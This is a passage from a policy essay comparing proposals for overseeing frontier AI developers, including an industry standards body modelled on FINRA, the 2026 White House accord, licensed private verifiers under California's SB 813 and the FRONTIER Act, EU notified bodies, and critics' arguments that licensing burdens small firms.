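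Supporters also expect an industry body to adapt faster than an agency. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, while a federal agency usually has to publish a draft and consider comments before it changes a binding rule. But FINRA's rules go through a similar process at the SEC, so an AI body would be much faster only if its supervisor let it change the tests without approving each change.

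Companies would also know what to expect, because a standards body would publish its protocol and set a fixed time for its review. Anthropic had no published standard to meet in June. This predictability may be one reason the idea was popular with Hassabis's competitors. In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it.

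But a month is a long time in this industry. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said developers now measure the time between model generations in weeks (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Companies that pay for the reviews would have a strong incentive to shorten them.

### From the White House to a private body

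Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would supervise the new body. It described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to oversee self-regulatory organisations, though the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also oversees one for the futures industry. The SEC's expertise is in securities, so it would have to learn how to judge an AI test.

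The plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

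OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies would call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, run it without government oversight, and try to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

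According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lacked the resources to do enough testing, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough.

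As of 4 December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the Authority or published a charter, though the target runs into 2027. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a separate voluntary declaration from November, in which ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, agreed to allow some independent testing.

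At least one of the founders also seems to doubt that a voluntary body would be enough. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a 308-word agreement. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the earlier plan, but the terms are much less demanding than those Hassabis called for.

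Each company should monitor its models with internal controls during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Mondaq points out that the accord creates no legal duty, penalties or supervising agency. The accord also does not define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish audit results. FINRA is a single examiner that applies the same rules to every member, whereas under the accord each company picks its own auditor and reports to its own board. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits.

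The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards this flexibility as a strength because companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promise, but concedes that a new company that had never signed would have no promise to break. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

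The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may be the most important part. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked the government for. It would be a weak waiver, because a voluntary statement by the President does not change the statute or stop private parties from suing.

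### FINRA without the SEC

The Authority's founders modelled it on FINRA but, as reported, left out government supervision. Repealing the law that makes brokers join FINRA and puts FINRA under the SEC would show how much that omission matters.

A broker that disliked a rule could resign and carry on trading. FINRA could still fine its members, but a member would pay only if it valued membership more than the money. The firms could rewrite the rules without public comment, and a small firm that thought its larger competitors had treated it unfairly could no longer appeal to the SEC. FINRA would also be more exposed to antitrust claims. In 1975, the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them.

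The planned Authority would be in roughly this position. It could announce that a model had failed a test, which might put off some customers and insurers, but the developer could still release the model. Stan notes that reports of the plan do not set out any enforcement powers.

The Authority's small membership would weaken it further. FINRA can risk offending one of its 3,200 members, but if three AI companies shared the Authority's costs equally, any one of them could take away a third of the budget by leaving.

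Companies outside the group have the opposite worry, that members will use the rules against them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. For brokers, SEC supervision partly addresses this worry, because outsiders can comment on a FINRA rule before it takes effect. The Authority's founders have not said whether outsiders would have a similar right.

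### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nguyen and colleagues published their article in July, when the plan still had the SEC as supervisor. They thought a body supervised in that way could be reasonable and that its problems were not a reason to delay. But most of their objections apply even more strongly to a body without a government supervisor.

They see the credit-rating agencies, whose issuer-pays model undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis, as the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A board with a public majority does not fully secure independence, because its public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

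Nguyen and colleagues would instead split the work into three parts and fund them differently:

- **Standards.** Only non-industry money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure.** The AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops benchmarks.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its national security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

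The proposal from Nguyen and colleagues is a bit like letting carmakers pay for the test track but not write the driving test or choose the examiner. Its main gap is that it does not specify where the non-industry money would come from. Tech Trenches would fund the whole body with public money, which solves that problem but gives up the stable industry funding that made the FINRA model attractive.

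The two critiques also disagree with Hassabis about who should write the tests. Hassabis would have the body develop them in consultation with the companies at first, because the companies know the most about their models. The body would later create secret tests of its own so that developers could not train their models to pass. Tech Trenches replies that the body could hire engineers away from the companies and have secret tests from the first day. That seems possible if the pay is good enough, although it would probably take longer to set up.

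Evaluators' independence is of little use if they cannot see the models. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies currently grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either. The access should include models used only internally. Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release, so it could miss dangers that arise during internal use. An industry body might get better access than outsiders, because it could make access a condition of membership.

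Some test results will be dangerous in themselves. A report on how a model breaks into power stations, for example, would be a national security secret, and FINRA has never had to handle a finding of that kind. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a prime target for spies. It would become a branch of the intelligence agencies if they took too much control, but it might leave serious dangers unexamined without their involvement.

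Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances should advise on test design but not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the developer would see confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of the most dangerous capabilities. Hassabis's plan to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories could accommodate these arrangements. The Authority would find them harder to set up without the government, because the government decides who gets a clearance.

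Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Hassabis hopes other countries will build on an American framework, but Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. They would also protect funding for tests in areas such as privacy, which the public may care about more than the companies do.

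Their last objection, the lack of reliable tests, applies to a public agency too. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Hassabis's regular updates would help with the benchmarks but not much with the outdated certificates. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, rather than one model's score on one date. This would make the AI body more like the real FINRA, which examines firms and brokers but does not approve each share they sell.

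## The case for licensing private verifiers instead of developers

Supporters of regulatory markets would let AI companies switch regulators, which a broker cannot do if it finds FINRA slow or clumsy. The government would license several private regulators, require each developer to hire one, and revoke the licence of any regulator that did its job badly.

### How a regulatory market would work

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first made it public in December 2019, when Clark worked for OpenAI, so he has worked throughout for companies with a stake in how AI is regulated.

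Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that current approaches to AI regulation have two gaps. The first, a "technical deficit", is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn a goal such as fairness into tests for AI systems quickly enough. Governments usually hope that industry standards bodies will supply the detail, but this creates the second gap, a "democratic deficit", because engineers who answer to nobody outside their industry end up making political choices.

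For some products this doesn't matter. In 1836, the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, and everyone agreed that the boilers on riverboats should not explode. People disagree much more about what makes a hiring algorithm fair. The standards often leave out the technical detail too. One international standard for AI management tells a company to set objectives such as fairness and assess its impacts, but the company decides what to measure. (Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read 14 such standards, which the public cannot freely inspect.)

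Their alternative has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators against the outcome and revokes the licences of those that fail.

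Hadfield and Clark's proposal is a little like Britain's annual car inspection. The driver picks a garage, the garage decides whether the car passes, and the government can stop a bad garage from testing. But the government also writes the car test, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let each private regulator design its own.

Supporters of licensing private regulators expect competition between them to produce better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also get licences in many countries and spread the cost of those tools across them.

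The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome. Self-driving cars crash often enough for the government to compare how safe each verifier's clients are. But an AI catastrophe might not happen for ten years, even if a verifier is careless. The government would then have to judge verifiers by their methods instead of their results, which would require much of the technical knowledge it had hoped the verifiers would provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

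### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers, and those that opted in would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to write ransomware, a hospital that lost its records in the attack could not sue the developer.

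Protection from liability gives companies a reason to join without a law that compels them, but that reason is strongest for moderate harms that happen fairly often. A company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt with or without the protection, so the offer adds little incentive to prevent one. A reckless developer could also stay out and risk being sued.

Ball's scheme could also lead certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, since developers will prefer the body that asks for least if every certificate brings the same legal protection. Ball would therefore have the government check that the private bodies are competent and independent, audit them regularly, and withdraw authorisation from any that ignored violations. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless or deceitful. A developer that chose a lax certifier would also risk losing its protection if the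 certifier lost its authorisation, because the protection depends on a certificate from an authorised body.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's design and ended up as something much weaker. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate first passed it in January 2026 by 31 votes to 7. On 30 August the Assembly passed an amended version by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the amendments with no votes against. The bill became law on 9 September. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how it changed:

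| Version | Who approves the verifiers | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The state Attorney General, for renewable terms of three years | Verifiers certify models and applications. Certified developers get help in court. Applicants and verifiers pay fees |
| January 2026 | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Fees remain, but the help in court has gone |
| June and July 2026 | The new commission, or another one if a separate bill creates it | The power to charge fees has gone. The bill takes effect only if AB 1405 passes |
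| Final law | The Government Operations Agency, an existing department | No new commission and no link to AB 1405 |

The legal benefit of certification was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. This was weaker than Ball's protection, which would block some lawsuits altogether, but it still gave developers much more reason to pay for a certificate than they have without it.

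The 2025 version also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. Under the final law, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verifiers, with working groups to advise on standards, procedures and criteria. Each verifier will report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no earlier than a year after its designation. The digest mentions no duty on developers to hire a verifier, so the scheme is closer to accreditation than to a licence.

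AB 1405 is a separate California bill on AI auditors. Its 2025 version would have had auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency, which would have published their details and taken reports of misconduct. The summer versions of SB 813 would have built on this with standards for the auditors' work and a process for deciding which of them qualified as verifiers. They also called for procedures to suspend or end an auditor's registration, which would have made the register partly like a licence.

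Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for examiners by requiring annual audits, while California's law only provides for approving examiners.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal started as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

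The sponsors wanted private verifiers because they considered these "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts them into three tiers, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

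| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and commission an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

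A company has to meet both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. An independent lab that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would therefore need neither an audit nor a verifier. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if better algorithms made dangerous models much cheaper to train.

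An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. For example, a company that promised to ask its model ten questions about biological weapons would pass an audit if it asked all ten, but a verifier would have to decide whether ten questions were enough.

Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate both, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. A model expected to help develop new medicines could also pass with more risk than one that writes advertisements.

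### Who can become a verifier

An applicant for a licence would give the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to name any subcontractors and describe its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from.

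The developer would choose the verifier. The bill does not specify who pays, but it requires the developer to "retain" a verifier, which suggests that the developer would pay, as clients usually do. For the annual audit, the bill bars payments that depend on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It does not repeat those rules for verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to include them in the conflict-of-interest regulations. Even then, a developer that disliked a report could hire a different verifier the next year.

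Several other terms would make it harder to hide a bad report. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

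If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a final one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding any of the following:

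- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work.
- It was no longer independent of the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It had broken its other duties under the bill.
- A model that it had verified did not meet the safety standard.

The last ground does not apply if the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

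Revocation matters more because verifiers face few other penalties. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier unless they could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The section on verifiers also sets fines for developers but none for verifiers. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would take the work if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But this protection removes the threat of a lawsuit, which gives auditors in other industries a reason to be careful.

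### What happens when the developer ignores the verifier?

Unless the risk was imminent, very little would happen under the July bill when a verifier found a problem. A developer must tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about each report, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. It could release a model the day after a verifier concluded that the model was unacceptably dangerous. ARI objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. Even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

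The scheme would also be slow to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. Developers could therefore be without a verifier for 18 months or more, and indefinitely if nobody qualified. ARI points out that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop.

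The office that grants the licences might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, higher pay for technical experts and wider powers to charge fees. The July bill creates the Under Secretary's office mostly through a definition. Its developer fees would cover only the cost of running the register, so examining and supervising verifiers would need other funding.

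Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill he introduced in November with Republican Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. The two schemes could work together, with the government testing for classified dangers and private verifiers checking the company's wider precautions.

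On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of revisions that would address some of these objections. The outline provides for guaranteed access, government assignment of evaluators and corrective orders. Verifiers already had a broad right of access in the July bill, so the other two changes matter more. Corrective orders would let the government act on a bad report before the danger became imminent, and assignment would stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

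The outline would also let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, reducing the risk of a gap while the market develops. Without this change, the bill's pre-emption clause would target laws such as Illinois's SB 315. Trahan had not released the full text of the revisions by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the strength of the new powers is unclear.

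### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union already uses private examiners, called notified bodies. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the EU, for example, needs a certificate from one. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, but a national authority designates it, monitors it and can withdraw its designation. About 50 organisations held a designation under the EU's medical device regulation in 2025.

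The EU AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI. A notified body must examine AI used as a safety component in a product that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device or a lift. Biometric systems may also need this examination if their developers have not fully applied the EU's common standards. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including those that sort job applications. General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which the European Commission enforces. They do not need a certificate from a notified body, so the EU's private certifiers do not decide whether a frontier model can go on sale.

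The medical device system supports ARI's worry about timing. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, and many notified bodies had to go through a long redesignation process. By 2023, the backlog was so large that the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. AI verifiers would have far fewer products to examine but would also start with far fewer experienced examiners.

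The system has also failed badly at least once. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. TÜV announced its visits, and the company hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The case shows that a certificate can mean little when the examiner sees only what the company wants it to see. It was mainly fraud by the manufacturer, and it does not show that TÜV was lenient to keep a client. EU rules now require unannounced inspections of device makers.

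### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

The main objection to private verifiers is that they would win clients by going easy on them. In most markets, the buyer wants a good product, but a developer that buys verification may mostly want permission to carry on, while the public needs the examination to be thorough. A verifier that would delay a launch by two days has a commercial advantage over one that would delay it by six weeks.

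This is worse in frontier AI because there are only about five developers to serve as clients. A verifier might have two of them as customers and lose half its income if one left. Even people who cared about safety would find it hard to write a damning report in that position.

Supporters reply that a lenient verifier would risk its licence, and with it the whole business. Whether that deters leniency depends on how likely the government is to catch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence is worth $200 million and leniency brings in an extra $20 million a year. A verifier that cared only about money would be lenient unless it thought this gave it more than a 10% chance each year of losing the licence.

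The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary one good way to raise that chance, by ordering a further assessment to check an earlier finding. A second verifier could repeat the first one's tests, so the government could find out that the first had been careless without waiting for a disaster. But an office with a small budget could not do this often.

The government must also be willing to revoke a verifier's licence. If there were only three verifiers and one examined the two largest developers, revoking its licence might leave those developers with no examiner, because the other two might not have enough staff to take them on. An official might well prefer to issue a warning. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by allowing a notified body's sound certificates to stay valid for nine months after it loses its designation, provided that a national authority confirms that the systems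 pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave any such arrangement to the Under Secretary's regulations.

Having the government assign verifiers to developers addresses the problem more directly, because a verifier could no longer win clients by being lenient or lose them by being strict. The developer could still pay for the verification. Some pressure would remain, since a verifier's staff might hope for a job at the developer, or the verifier might want to sell it other services, but conflict-of-interest rules can deal with much of that.

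Assigning verifiers to developers gives up part of what made the market attractive. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to answer to the government through licensing and to developers through competition. Under assignment, a developer could no longer reward a verifier for being quicker or having better tests. The government could instead send more work to the verifiers that found real problems without wasting developers' time. But it would need to know which ones those were, and the verifiers would start to look a lot like government contractors. Their main advantage over a public agency would then be that they could hire faster and pay more.

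## The case against licensing, and what it costs small firms

AI companies would have to spend money on being examined, whether by a public agency, an industry body or a licensed verifier. Critics of licensing argue that large companies can easily afford this and their challengers can't, so a policy meant to restrain a few powerful companies would end up protecting them.

Critics of licensing disagree about most other things. Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, wants a new federal agency. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two free-market policy analysts, argued against such an agency in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, take a middle position in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They support independent audits but doubt that licensing would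 work.

### How a licence can protect incumbents

In his Brookings article, Wheeler bases his argument on radio, where he describes a system of more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Only licence holders could compete, some came close to being monopolies, and they turned their economic power into political power. He thinks an AI licence would be a similar "golden ticket".

The comparison with radio licensing is weaker than it looks because radio frequencies are scarce. Two stations in the same town can't share a frequency, so giving it to one company means refusing another. An AI regulator could license every developer that qualified, so a licence would protect incumbents mainly through the cost of getting it.

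The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the expense of pre-release approval much more easily than a start-up can. If complying with a licence costs every company $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the licence takes half of the small company's profit and one two-thousandth of the large one's.

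Some of the cost of licensing would grow with the company, since a large developer has more models and staff to examine. But even a developer with one model would have to learn the rules, run the tests and write up the results.

Waiting for a licence could cost a start-up more than the paperwork. If the start-up spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell, a three-month review costs it $60 million, or 12 times the compliance bill. A large developer can keep selling its previous model during the review.

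The costs also add up if a company has to satisfy several regulators. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) notes that more than 20 states have their own comprehensive privacy standards, and that small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of complying with them. State AI licences could burden small firms in the same way, which is one argument for federal pre-emption.

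Chilson (2025) extended the worry beyond the AI industry in testimony to a House subcommittee. He expects AI tools to help small teams compete with much larger companies in many industries, such as media. If licensing made those tools scarcer, it would also protect the large companies in those industries from competition.

### What would the regulator test?

Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of good tests for catastrophic risk was one of the main obstacles to approval regulation. Guha and colleagues add that general-purpose models are hard to test even for ordinary risks. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash and can reproduce those crashes. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything people will use it for, so a regulator can't reproduce all of those uses in a test.

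This objection is strong against licensing AI for safety in general, but weaker against the frontier proposals, which mostly concern a few specific dangers. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without knowing all of the model's uses.

AEI argues that a certificate would give the public a false sense of security, because even developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate hallucinations (confident false answers). An examiner could still catch some dangerous models without catching every error, but companies and the public might treat a pass as proof of safety.

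Updates are a more practical problem, since requiring a new application for each one would delay security fixes. The FDA has faced this with medical devices that use AI, having authorised 950 of them by August 2024. It has been exploring plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, so that one approval covers them all. Guha and colleagues note that such a plan would not cover using the device on a different group of patients. A chatbot's users change all the time, so it would be hard to set a similar limit for frontier models.

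Guha and colleagues also question whether a model is the right thing to license. Making a biological weapon takes materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, so they suggest that auditing the companies that make DNA to order might prevent more attacks than restricting models. They also show that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots of 2023, but models have improved a great deal since then and that comparison is out of date. The argument for auditing DNA companies still holds, though it doesn't extend to cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

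A regulator without a clear test has a lot of discretion, and some critics expect politicians to exploit it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the Cato Institute, argues that a vetting agency would probably punish companies the government disliked. But he thinks the informal system behind the June order is even worse, because an agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. Although he is a prominent opponent of licensing, his position is fairly close to that of supporters who want a statute to replace the present system. They still disagree about whether the statute should require approval in advance.

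Critics also raise a constitutional objection. If a model's answers count as speech, requiring approval before release could be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts rarely allow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect models or their output to some degree but does not rule out regulation. How easily a licensing law could be defended would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A rule against helping people build weapons would be easier to defend than one against offensive answers.

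### Delay has victims too

In 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models must be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, responded with the history of beta blockers, a class of heart medicines. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

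People blame drug regulators for approving a harmful drug, but rarely for a death that an unapproved drug would have prevented. Even honest, competent officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. The same would apply to an AI regulator that held back a model capable of spotting rare diseases or finding security flaws in hospital software.

Out of Control adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. But research and trials, not FDA review, take up most of that development time. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018, down from 2.8 years for drug applications in 1986–1992. Ten months would still be far too long for a frontier model, though Hassabis's proposed review would last at most 30 days.

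The harm from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient waiting for the first effective drug has nothing, but a hospital waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one and loses only the improvement. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot, though, because a general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users. The critics are right that a regulator should count this loss. It would not justify releasing a model with a real chance of causing a pandemic, but it is a good reason not to spend three months reviewing a model that is only slightly better than the last one.

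### Who applies for an open-weight model?

A drug application has a sponsor, usually a company that expects to earn money from the drug. Anyone can download and modify the published weights of an open-weight model, so it may have thousands of versions, many made by students or volunteers who earn nothing from their work. They have little reason to pay for a licence application, and a university laboratory may not have the money.

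Medicine has a similar problem. When an old drug is off patent, any manufacturer can sell it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the trials that would prove a new use. The use can remain unapproved even if it would help patients.

Wheeler doubts that a licensing requirement would stop unlicensed models. The FCC sends out vans with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate radio stations, and it once found one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be similar, with people modifying free models at home. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* describes Thierer's related worry that finding every unlicensed developer would take "Orwellian" surveillance.

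Pirate AI is a serious problem for a licence that covers every model, but less so for one that covers only frontier models. A person with a laptop can modify a published model but can't train a frontier model, because that takes a large data centre. A frontier licence would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

Koonin, in a paper hosted by Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI but argues that no single country can limit which capabilities exist. An American licence would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability only until somebody abroad released it. That delay could be useful if defenders used it to fix vulnerable software.

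Open models also help outsiders find flaws. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief by the same group as the Guha paper, warns that licensing could impede safety research by people with few resources. A legislature could reduce this risk by exempting research, but it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

### What the critics would use instead

Wheeler compares his conduct standards with building codes, which can require a house to survive an earthquake without telling the builder how to drive a nail. Unlike a frontier licence, the standards would cover small developers. That is an advantage for safety, but it would impose compliance costs on small firms.

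Guha and colleagues would start by having companies report serious incidents to the government, as airlines and drug companies already do, so that officials could see which dangers were real before writing detailed rules. This requires much less expertise than approving models. They also want independent audits with government oversight, though they admit that extensive audits would also burden small companies more than large ones. Because companies can report incidents only after they happen, reporting is most useful for problems that start small.

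Liability would leave the choice of precautions to the developer. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) suggests that courts compare the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. For example, if a $1 million filter would have cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it would have saved $5 million on average, so a developer that left it out was careless. This calculation works only when a court can estimate the probability of harm, which would be very hard for a pandemic.

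Zhang would also rely on competition. If one chatbot gives false or biased answers, users can consult another chatbot or a newspaper, so he wants the government to stop any company from dominating the market. He thinks this makes licences unnecessary for several problems with what chatbots write. But the argument doesn't apply to the dangers that prompted the frontier bills, because the availability of a careful chatbot doesn't stop another one from helping somebody make a weapon.

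*Out of Control* proposes adding voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats. But incumbents can still influence the rules even without licensing. The Cato Institute notes that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, though its rules may eventually govern them.

### How much does regulation reduce entry?

No country has licensed frontier models for long enough to measure the effect on new companies. The best evidence comes from other industries, though not all of it applies equally well to AI.

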